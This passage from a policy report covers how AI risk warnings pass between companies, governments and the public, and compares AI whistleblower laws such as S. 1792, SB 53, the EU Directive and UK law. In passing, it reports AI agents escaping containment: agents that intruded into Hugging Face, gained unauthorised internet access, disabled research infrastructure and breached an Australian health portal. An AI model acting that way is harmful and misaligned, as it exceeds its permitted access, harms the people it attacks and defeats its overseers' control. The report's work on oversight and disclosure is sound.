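| Company to government | Incidents, test results, training plans | Named staff at a technical body or specialist agency | Encryption, limits on use in court, exemption from public-records requests | Fear of liability |
| Company to company | Ways past safeguards, threats, dangerous capabilities | Safety and security staff at other developers | Limits on use, competition-law cover, removal of names | Fear of helping a rival |
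| Government to government | Warnings, test methods and findings | Partner institutes, or a designated office in a rival state | Agreed thresholds, rules on passing information further | Fear of revealing secrets or a technical lead |
| Government to public | The type of danger, its extent and the response | Everyone | Removal of harmful detail | Fear of helping attackers, or of embarrassment |

### From company to government

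American developers already have several ways to tell the federal government about a danger. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee in June that many have voluntary one-to-one channels with the government, including with CAISI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that six large AI companies support.

On 14 July, the day after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury, the Department of War and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, manage it. The clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and passes on confirmed flaws through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Participation is voluntary, and the White House declined to name the companies involved, according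 to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Gold Eagle doesn't replace incident reporting, so a developer whose model had escaped would have to report the escape elsewhere.

Developers send California officials confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries give officials a rare view of models that the public cannot yet use. Cal OES publishes neither the summaries nor a count of them on the portal, so the public can't tell whether developers submit them on time or whether officials use them.

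For a channel to work in an emergency, companies and agencies need to know in advance whom to contact. Each should name at least two people who answer at any hour, and test the contact details regularly. If Hugging Face had had a list of contacts at every frontier developer, it could have asked them all within the hour whose model was attacking it.

The submission system should encrypt a report on the sender's computer so that only the receiving team can read it. If the danger is an AI agent loose in the company's network, staff should write and send the report from a separate device, because the agent may be able to read their messages.

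The government official on duty needs to know what kind of danger a company is reporting, how urgent it is and what the company has done so far. Only a few specialists should see the description of the method that makes the model dangerous, and the system should record everyone who opens the description. Before passing a lesson on to other developers, the agency should remove the company's name, even if rivals can sometimes guess it.

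The best American model for legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections. The shared material is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, the company keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege, and federal agencies can use the material only for cybersecurity. Companies can also share such information with each other without antitrust liability.

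An AI channel could not rely on this law alone. The law probably doesn't cover, for instance, a finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. It also lapsed in autumn 2025 and again in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), although industry groups say that Gold Eagle depends on it.

The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House's defence bill would extend the law through 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Earlier short extensions came in stopgap funding bills, and talks on the next such bill were still open in early December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Companies therefore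 can't be sure the protection will still exist when they next have something to report.

Limits on lawsuits are difficult to draft. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. If a safe harbour covered every reported event, a company could escape responsibility for its worst failures by reporting them. A narrower rule would keep the report itself out of court but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. California could still have sued OpenAI under such a rule, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

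Companies will lose interest in a channel if they never hear back. The agency should acknowledge an urgent report within hours, tell the company within days whether it agrees with the assessment, and later explain what it did with the information. This takes staff, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns governments not to assume that a duty to report gives them the capacity to respond.

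It is also becoming less clear which part of the US government should receive a warning. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October is meant to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, has no visible role in the force, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). In November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organisations may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July.

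### From company to company

Other developers often have the most immediate use for a warning, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on theirs. The main channel between them is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. It covers flaws that let people bypass safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use the information for nine listed purposes related to safety and security, such as designing evaluations or preparing for incidents, but not to improve their products.

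In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The update does not specify how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly they shared them or which flaws they fixed as a result. The full agreement was not public when a commenter discussed it in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders could not examine whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

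Companies have the strongest incentive to share information that protects their own business. *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing page that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share methods for detecting distillation. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, can spread dangerous capabilities without the original model's safeguards, and it also helps competitors catch up.

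A company that tells its rivals about a containment failure gains much less. The public does not know whether OpenAI told other members about the unauthorised internet access its staff noticed in May. The agreement arguably covered that incident, since the capabilities of concern include model autonomy.

The Forum argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. Keeping the two systems legally separate is sensible, but the case against compulsory near-miss reports is weaker, because the Forum's members would bear the new duty and have published nothing to show that their voluntary system catches the same events. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to improve security at AI companies. It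 rated self-regulation with voluntary collaboration lowest for both security and likely compliance, though this approach also put little burden on industry.

Competition law matters here because private exchanges between rivals can also lead to agreements on prices or release dates. The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, but Meserole wants clearer official guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control rules. A sound rule would let companies share warnings but require each to decide separately how to respond. If several companies ought to delay releases, a government should ask them to.

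Under Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This is fair for routine exchanges because it prevents free-riding. But it's a bad rule for urgent warnings, since a dangerous model can hurt people whether or not its developer has contributed. Elon Musk's AI company, for example, isn't a member of the Forum, though the Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

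An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) could include more organisations. ISACs collect warnings about attacks and distribute them to their members. California sponsors its public bodies' enrolment in an ISAC for state and local governments. The proposed AI version could connect developers with organisations that their models might attack, such as Hugging Face, which isn't in the Forum either.

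Meserole advises governments to strengthen existing channels because building new institutions takes longer. He is probably right about speed, but the Forum's agreement covers only six companies. It is unclear whether the proposed AI centre has started work. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a related proposal for the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. This designation would give an AI centre an obvious government partner.

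### Between governments

An AI system built in one country can do damage in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. In such a case, a report to American officials protects Australians only if those officials pass it on. They may hesitate because a detailed warning can reveal intelligence sources, or because the company shared the information on the condition that only one agency would see it. A company's agreement with its own government should therefore state which foreign partners can see a report.

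The international network of AI safety institutes is a natural route for sharing information between allies. Its members already collaborate on evaluations and joint testing, and have agreements with frontier developers. Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers the network the most viable home for cross-border teams that could respond quickly to an AI crisis, and suggests building on groups of countries that already share intelligence. The public cannot tell whether any institute has used the network to pass on an urgent warning.

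The United States and China have much less trust to build on. They discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When talks began in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

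On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the US calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The quoted passages do not define "incident".

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting planned for November took place, and there is no public sign that either side has used the channel.

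Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The United States has no national law requiring this. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company as they did into Hugging Face, the United States would have to notify China under Triolo's threshold but might not have to under Chan's.

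The call would be worth making because China might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. An official could explain that an AI agent had escaped, list the internet addresses it was using and describe the efforts to stop it. None of this would reveal how the company built the model.

### From governments to the public

Governments have good reasons to keep some AI warnings secret. Announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can alert attackers to it, and companies may write less candid reports if they expect them to be published. Some information, such as a method for getting a model to help make a weapon, may remain dangerous for years.

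But secrecy also protects officials who ignore warnings and companies that send poor ones, so both may prefer it. The halt to CAISI's publications in June showed how easily a government can stop releasing its assessments while testing continues. People who could be harmed also need enough information to protect themselves.

The agency can avoid much of this conflict by treating information about a danger differently from information about its own work. Each quarter, it could safely publish how many reports it received, how long it took to reply and how many reports led a company to change something. An exemption from public-records requests should cover dangerous details and genuine trade secrets, but not the fact that reports exist. California's annual summaries of incidents, due from 2027, are a start, but a failing channel could go unnoticed for a year between them.

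Secrecy in individual cases could end after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a named official renewed it and recorded the reason. Software researchers often do something similar when they give the maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. There may be no fix for dangerous biological knowledge, so some cases would stay secret much longer. Since the public cannot review those cases, an inspector or a legislative committee with full access should review them.

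### A worked example

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that, after some cheap extra training, the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. Several rivals have similarly capable models, and one publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53 probably does not require the company to report a critical safety incident. If the company assesses the danger as a risk from internal use, California might receive a summary up to three months later, but a responsible company would act much sooner.

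| When | Tell governments | Tell rival developers | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | What the model can do, how certain the result is, who has access and what the company has done | The general type of help to test for before releasing a model, without the method | Nothing yet |
| First week | The full method, for a few cleared specialists who try to reproduce the result | Test questions without answers, and safeguards that worked | Nothing yet, unless people need a warning to protect themselves |
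| First month | The cause, the fixes and which other models are affected | Combined results from all the companies, without names | That models have reached this level, how many developers checked and what they changed |

On the first day the company should contact CAISI, and UK AISI if it has a testing agreement there. It should alert its rivals the same day, even if no official has replied. If the alarm were false, they would only have run some unnecessary tests. But they might suspect a trick to slow them down, so it would help if a government confirmed the warning later in the week.

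Independent biologists with secure facilities should also see the evidence in the first week, because a company's own staff may overestimate what a novice could do in a real laboratory. The exact prompts, the extra training data, the model's answers and the modified weights should stay restricted after the public announcement, and rival companies can test their own models without this material.

The company that publishes its weights poses the hardest problem, because it cannot recall copies already downloaded. If its model has the same capability, keeping the danger secret gains little time. Officials should then quickly warn companies that sell synthetic DNA, so they can screen orders more closely.

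Chinese developers may have similar models, but the US–China channel is for incidents, and this finding is not yet an incident. The planned exchange on testing would be a better place to raise it. American officials could recommend that China test for the capability, without explaining how to produce it.

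## Writing legal protection for insiders who report danger

Formal channels give the government only the information a company chooses to share or is legally required to share. When a company does not disclose a danger, the government may hear of it only from an employee, who risks her job and a great deal of money by speaking. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk, but most protect people who report lawbreaking, and many AI dangers don't involve breaking the law.

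### Why ordinary law falls short

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection, since most frontier developers are based in the state. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or to someone inside the company.

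LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. A tester who warned the government could not rely on section 1102.5 unless the release broke some law. Courts in many states forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, which might protect her, but she could not be confident of that before she reported.

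Trade secret law adds to the risk for insiders who report danger. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be covered, so the company could sue her as well as dismiss her.

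### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

These gaps attracted little attention until 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI required departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

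In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate public disclosure if those routes failed.

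Lawyers for the OpenAI staff also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. People worried about AI safety had to rely on securities law because no more relevant law was available. LawAI points out that OpenAI's apology did not change the law, and that most companies in most places can still ask staff to sign similar terms.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the agreements, and his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives such contracts as a reason for legislating. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) followed in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. S. 1792 covered contractors from the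 start, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

### Which dangers count

A drafter's most important decision is which reports the law will protect. S. 1792 lists three kinds:

- a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

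The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a police chief's warning that too few officers were on patrol. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. By that test, a general fear that AI will escape human control is too vague. A warning that agents in next week's test can reach the internet through a particular server is specific, and it is substantial if the agents are good at hacking. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe. Illinois and New York already apply similar standards to private employees.

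Supporters of S. 1792 tend to overlook a weakness in its wording. The bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a substantial and specific danger, though Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger. An employee who goes to the authorities on the day she discovers a problem, before her managers have had time to respond, may not qualify. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

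SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the law's reporting rules. LawAI criticised an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, because it would not protect somebody who reported that a model gave excellent advice on attacks with conventional explosives. The final law lowered the number to 50 but still requires the harm to arise in one of several listed ways, which do not include conventional explosives. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a drafting guide for legislators, recommends covering dangers however they arise.

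SB 53 separately protects reports that a developer has violated the act. This matters because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores a danger may well be breaking the law by breaking its own published rules.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 works in a similar way. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. It has no separate category for dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger can be a breach. The Directive also covers breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to.

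British law is older than any of these and broader in one respect. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reveals that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law is broken and only one person is at risk. But it doesn't mention national security or economic damage, so a worker who feared that a model would empty bank accounts would have to show a likely crime or breach of a legal duty.

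### What the insider must believe, and who is covered

Under all of these laws, the insider can be wrong as long as her belief was reasonable. S. 1792, SB 53 and the Directive word this test slightly differently, and British law also requires her to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. For AI, it matters whose idea of "reasonable" applies, because a failure that worries an experienced tester may sound far-fetched to a judge. Ganz and Koch suggest asking what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same situation.

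The laws differ far more in whom they protect. S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The Directive covers almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping. British law covers employees and a wider group of "workers" that includes agency staff, but it excludes many genuinely self-employed consultants. SB 53 is the narrowest and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

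Legal protections for whistleblowers can easily overlook outside evaluators. If an employee of a testing organisation reported a developer to the authorities, S. 1792 would stop the testing organisation from dismissing her. Because the bill protects individuals, it is much less clear that it would stop the developer from cancelling the organisation's contract. Ganz and Koch propose protecting "persons", a term that in American law includes organisations. This small change becomes more valuable as governments come to rely on outside auditors.

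Ganz and Koch also want the law to explicitly cover warnings people give as part of their job. Safety researchers are employed to find dangers, so an employer can argue that a researcher who reported one was only doing her work and made no protected disclosure.

### Who may receive the report

S. 1792 lets an insider report to the Attorney General, a "regulatory or law enforcement agency", an appropriate regulatory official, or any member or committee of Congress. She can also tell her supervisor or anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem.

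CAISI doesn't fit this list well. Its staff are the best able to understand a technical warning, but it isn't a regulator, so a company could argue that a report to CAISI isn't protected. Congress should prevent this by naming CAISI in the bill. SB 53 avoids the problem by allowing reports to California's Attorney General or "a federal authority", which would include CAISI. Oddly, SB 53 doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though that office receives incident reports under the same law.

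Under British law, a worker qualifies for protection most easily by telling her employer or a "prescribed person", a body on an official list. The list has included regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive but not UK AISI. She can still qualify by telling another body, but she must meet extra conditions, for instance that she has already told her employer and that going to that body was reasonable in the circumstances. The government has a consultation open until 8 January 2027, and adding UK AISI to the list would be a simple change to ask for.

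The Directive lets an insider report to a national authority or a relevant EU body, such as the AI Office, without telling her employer first. It also protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

S. 1792 and SB 53 don't protect people who go to the press. Ganz and Koch advise American legislators against adding such protection, but they overstate their case by calling it unprecedented in the United States. The police chief in *Chambers* had spoken to a newspaper, and the law protecting federal employees covers some public disclosures. Still, drafters have good reason to be more careful with AI, because a public description of how a model can help make a weapon may itself be dangerous.

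### Contracts and arbitration

No contract can waive the rights S. 1792 creates, so an employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report to an official. The bill also overrides agreements that require disputes to go to arbitration or mediation first. Companies often include such clauses in employment contracts, and arbitration usually takes place in private, so other employees may never learn that a colleague complained of retaliation.

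But the bill would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem. It forbids retaliation for a protected report, and an employee who refuses to sign an exit agreement hasn't made one. It also doesn't protect public criticism, which the non-disparagement terms covered. A provision aimed at the events of 2024 would forbid companies from making earned pay or equity conditional on a promise of silence about safety.

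SB 53 is stricter on confidentiality clauses, since a developer may not even adopt a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This helps because an unenforceable clause still frightens people who don't know it is unenforceable. But SB 53 does not expressly ban arbitration, and a state ban would probably conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. British law voids any agreement that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, and the Directive bars waivers, including agreements to arbitrate future disputes.

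### Remedies and the burden of proof

An employee who won under S. 1792 would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. Whether this is enough depends on what counts as pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if equity counts, but only $480,000 to $620,000 if it doesn't. She could probably recover lost equity under case law, but Ganz and Koch want the statute to include it explicitly.

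Money also comes too late for some people. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country before any hearing, so Ganz and Koch recommend a temporary right to stay. They would also let courts order an employer to reinstate a whistleblower while the case continues.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely admit to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, so the outcome of such a case may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

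S. 1792 borrows its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The employer can then win only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. SB 53 has the same two steps. Under the Directive, if an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Ganz and Koch would presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of her report, as another California law does.

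The procedure in S. 1792 has two problems for employees, each of which would take one sentence to fix. An employee must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and she can sue only if 180 days pass without a final decision. The bill allows six years for the lawsuit, a limit that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts with the shorter period for federal employees. But the aviation rules that govern the complaint give her only 90 days to file it, so an employee who relied on the six years might already be too late. The bill also expressly applies a burden of proof that favours employees to the complaint, but doesn't repeat it for the lawsuit.

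| Decision | S. 1792 and amendment 6115 | SB 53 | EU Directive with the AI Act | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if the employer fails to respond properly | Yes, if they result from a catastrophic risk | No, but neglecting a risk may breach the AI Act | Yes, if they threaten health or safety |
| Who can use it | Employees and contractors, present and former | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees and other workers |
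| Outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | State Attorney General, federal authorities | National authorities and EU bodies; sometimes the public | Listed bodies; others on extra conditions |
| Terms that forbid reporting | Unenforceable | Unlawful to adopt or enforce | Unenforceable | Void |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, costs | Court orders, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Compensation with no upper limit |
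| After the employee's initial showing | Employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Employer must justify its action | Employer usually has to show its reason |
| Forced arbitration | Barred | No express ban | Barred | Generally unenforceable |

### Where S. 1792 stands in December 2026

S. 1792 has not become law. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two organisations sent a letter of support to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a full debate but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, and there is no public sign that it has moved since.

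The shortcut often fails. The same month, Senator Rand Paul's objection stopped a different bill, which would have required an emergency off switch in advanced AI models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. A whistleblower law is less open to that objection because it sets no rules for how companies build AI.

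The defence bill offers another route, but filing an amendment only makes it available for a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments that senators filed and the Senate left on the table. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain in mid-November. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what to attach to the final text, and chip exports to China were attracting the most attention.

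Negotiators could still include the whistleblower protections. If they don't, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Three of the original sponsors are Democrats, so a new version should have a reasonable chance there.

### An engineer's warning before the event

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer builds the isolated networks in which the company tests its models. She discovers that agents in an upcoming hacking test could reach the internet through a server that downloads software. She tells her manager, who decides to run the test anyway. She then sends a two-page description of the problem to a government office, and a month later the company dismisses her. Nobody has been hurt, and the test may still go well.

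If she works in California and writes to CAISI, no federal whistleblower law written for AI protects her today. If S. 1792 were in force, her report would probably qualify, because the danger is specific, agents hacking on the open internet plausibly threaten public safety, and her manager's decision looks like a failure to respond. That last point would be much weaker if she had written to CAISI before telling him. The company's best remaining argument would be that CAISI is not a regulatory agency. Amendment 6115 would probably give the same result, since its protections are nearly identical.

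SB 53 applies to her because managing the risk that a model escapes is part of her job, and CAISI qualifies as a recipient because it is a federal authority. She would have more difficulty showing that the danger is large enough, since she needs reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk. She could argue that the agents might attack a hospital or a power company, but her employer would reply that a breakout was far more likely to end in embarrassment.

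She has a better argument if the company promised in its published safety framework to isolate agents during dangerous tests. Running the test without proper isolation could then violate SB 53. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect her for reporting such a violation, and section 1102.5 would also protect a colleague in any other job. She would be wise to read the framework before writing her report and to quote the promise she thinks the company is breaking. She should also send the report to California's Attorney General, whom SB 53 names and who would count as law enforcement under S. 1792.

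If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could write to the AI Office under the Directive. She would have to connect her warning to a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk. This is fairly easy for a model the company sells in Europe and harder for a research model it will never release. But the Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to think their report fell within its scope, so she shouldn't lose protection over an honest mistake about the model's legal status.

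In London, her fear for people's safety could qualify even if the company has broken no law, provided she reasonably believes that someone is likely to be harmed. That would be hard to show if she expected only stolen data, though she might then point to a likely breach of a legal duty. If she wrote to UK AISI, she would also have to meet the extra conditions for bodies that aren't on the list of prescribed persons. It helps a great deal that she told her manager first. She probably has a good case, but she would be taking a risk that she could avoid if UK AISI were on the list.

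### Objections from the companies' side

Companies have fair reason to worry about trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. This is a good argument against unlimited protection, but S. 1792 protects only reports to officials or within the company. A drafter could narrow the protection further, roughly as the Directive does, to information the insider reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the danger, which would cover the engineer's two pages but not a copy of the model.

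The law should give an insider clear immunity for the trade secrets she needs to reveal when reporting a danger. S. 1792 protects "any lawful act" of providing information but does not mention trade secrets. If the danger breaks no law, the 2016 trade secret immunity may not apply, and the company could then claim that her report was unlawful. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for all protected disclosures, which would cover her in this case too.

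A report can also leak after it arrives. S. 1792 lets an insider write to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but most of their offices are not set up to store instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. LawAI suggests a designated government channel and notes that companies might worry less if it were the only channel the law protected. A designated channel is a good idea, but insiders also need at least one protected route outside the executive branch, because the White House's interference with CAISI in 2026 shows how quickly a single office can lose its independence.

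Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. The reasonable-belief test excludes claims that no competent person would make. Ganz and Koch would ignore motive, which seems right for a warning about safety, because an engineer who hates her manager may still have found a real security flaw in the network. The Directive does, however, require member states to punish deliberate lies. S. 1792 has no such penalty, but it doesn't protect a person who knows her claim is false, because she can't reasonably believe it.

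The worry about poor performers is more serious, because an employee who expects to lose her job could send a report to the authorities and then call her dismissal retaliation. An employer with dated records of poor work from before the report can usually rebut this claim, even under the demanding "clear and convincing" standard. The 90-day presumption that Ganz and Koch propose would make such claims more tempting, and a small company with informal records could struggle to rebut them. Frontier developers have large legal and personnel departments, so the burden on them is probably acceptable.

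### The complaint that SB 53 covers too few people

SB 53 draws the opposite complaint, that it is too narrow. LawAI thought the bill was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy". The bill at least covered contractors, but the enacted law covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Covering a narrow group has some advantages, because companies know whom they must inform of their rights and the people covered are the most likely to understand what they see.

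But someone outside this group may be the first to see a sign of a problem. The people who maintain research infrastructure, like the part that OpenAI's agents disabled in July, may have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. The same goes for a contractor who reviews logs, or a former employee who recognises an old fault in a new incident. California employees outside the group can use section 1102.5 if they can identify a violation of law. If they only have evidence of a serious danger, SB 53 does not protect them, and they would have to work out their legal status before deciding whether to speak.

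S. 1792 shows that a law can cover more people with few extra words. California could cover everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors and former staff, while keeping its limits on what they may report and to whom. Those limits provide most of the protection for trade secrets and dangerous information, so covering more people would add little risk of leaks.

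## Receiving an insider's report and following it up

When an insider reports a concern, someone has to read the report, check it and act on it without revealing who sent it. LawAI told California policymakers that handling reports well may matter more than protecting the people who send them. Governments and companies have made several promises about this work but have published almost nothing about how it is going.

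### From a doubt to a report

Employees often raise doubts about safety with colleagues first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that a colleague then wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying. Employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar conversations in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Much of this talk was about the pace of AI development, which no complaints office can investigate, but a specific warning can easily go unnoticed in it.

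The engineer who finds that agents in an upcoming hacking test could reach the internet first needs advice on whether the danger is real and whether the law protects her if she reports it. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes an insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes another who believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. That belief is often wrong. For example, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains that a company can't lawfully use such an agreement to stop someone reporting a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in encouraging them.

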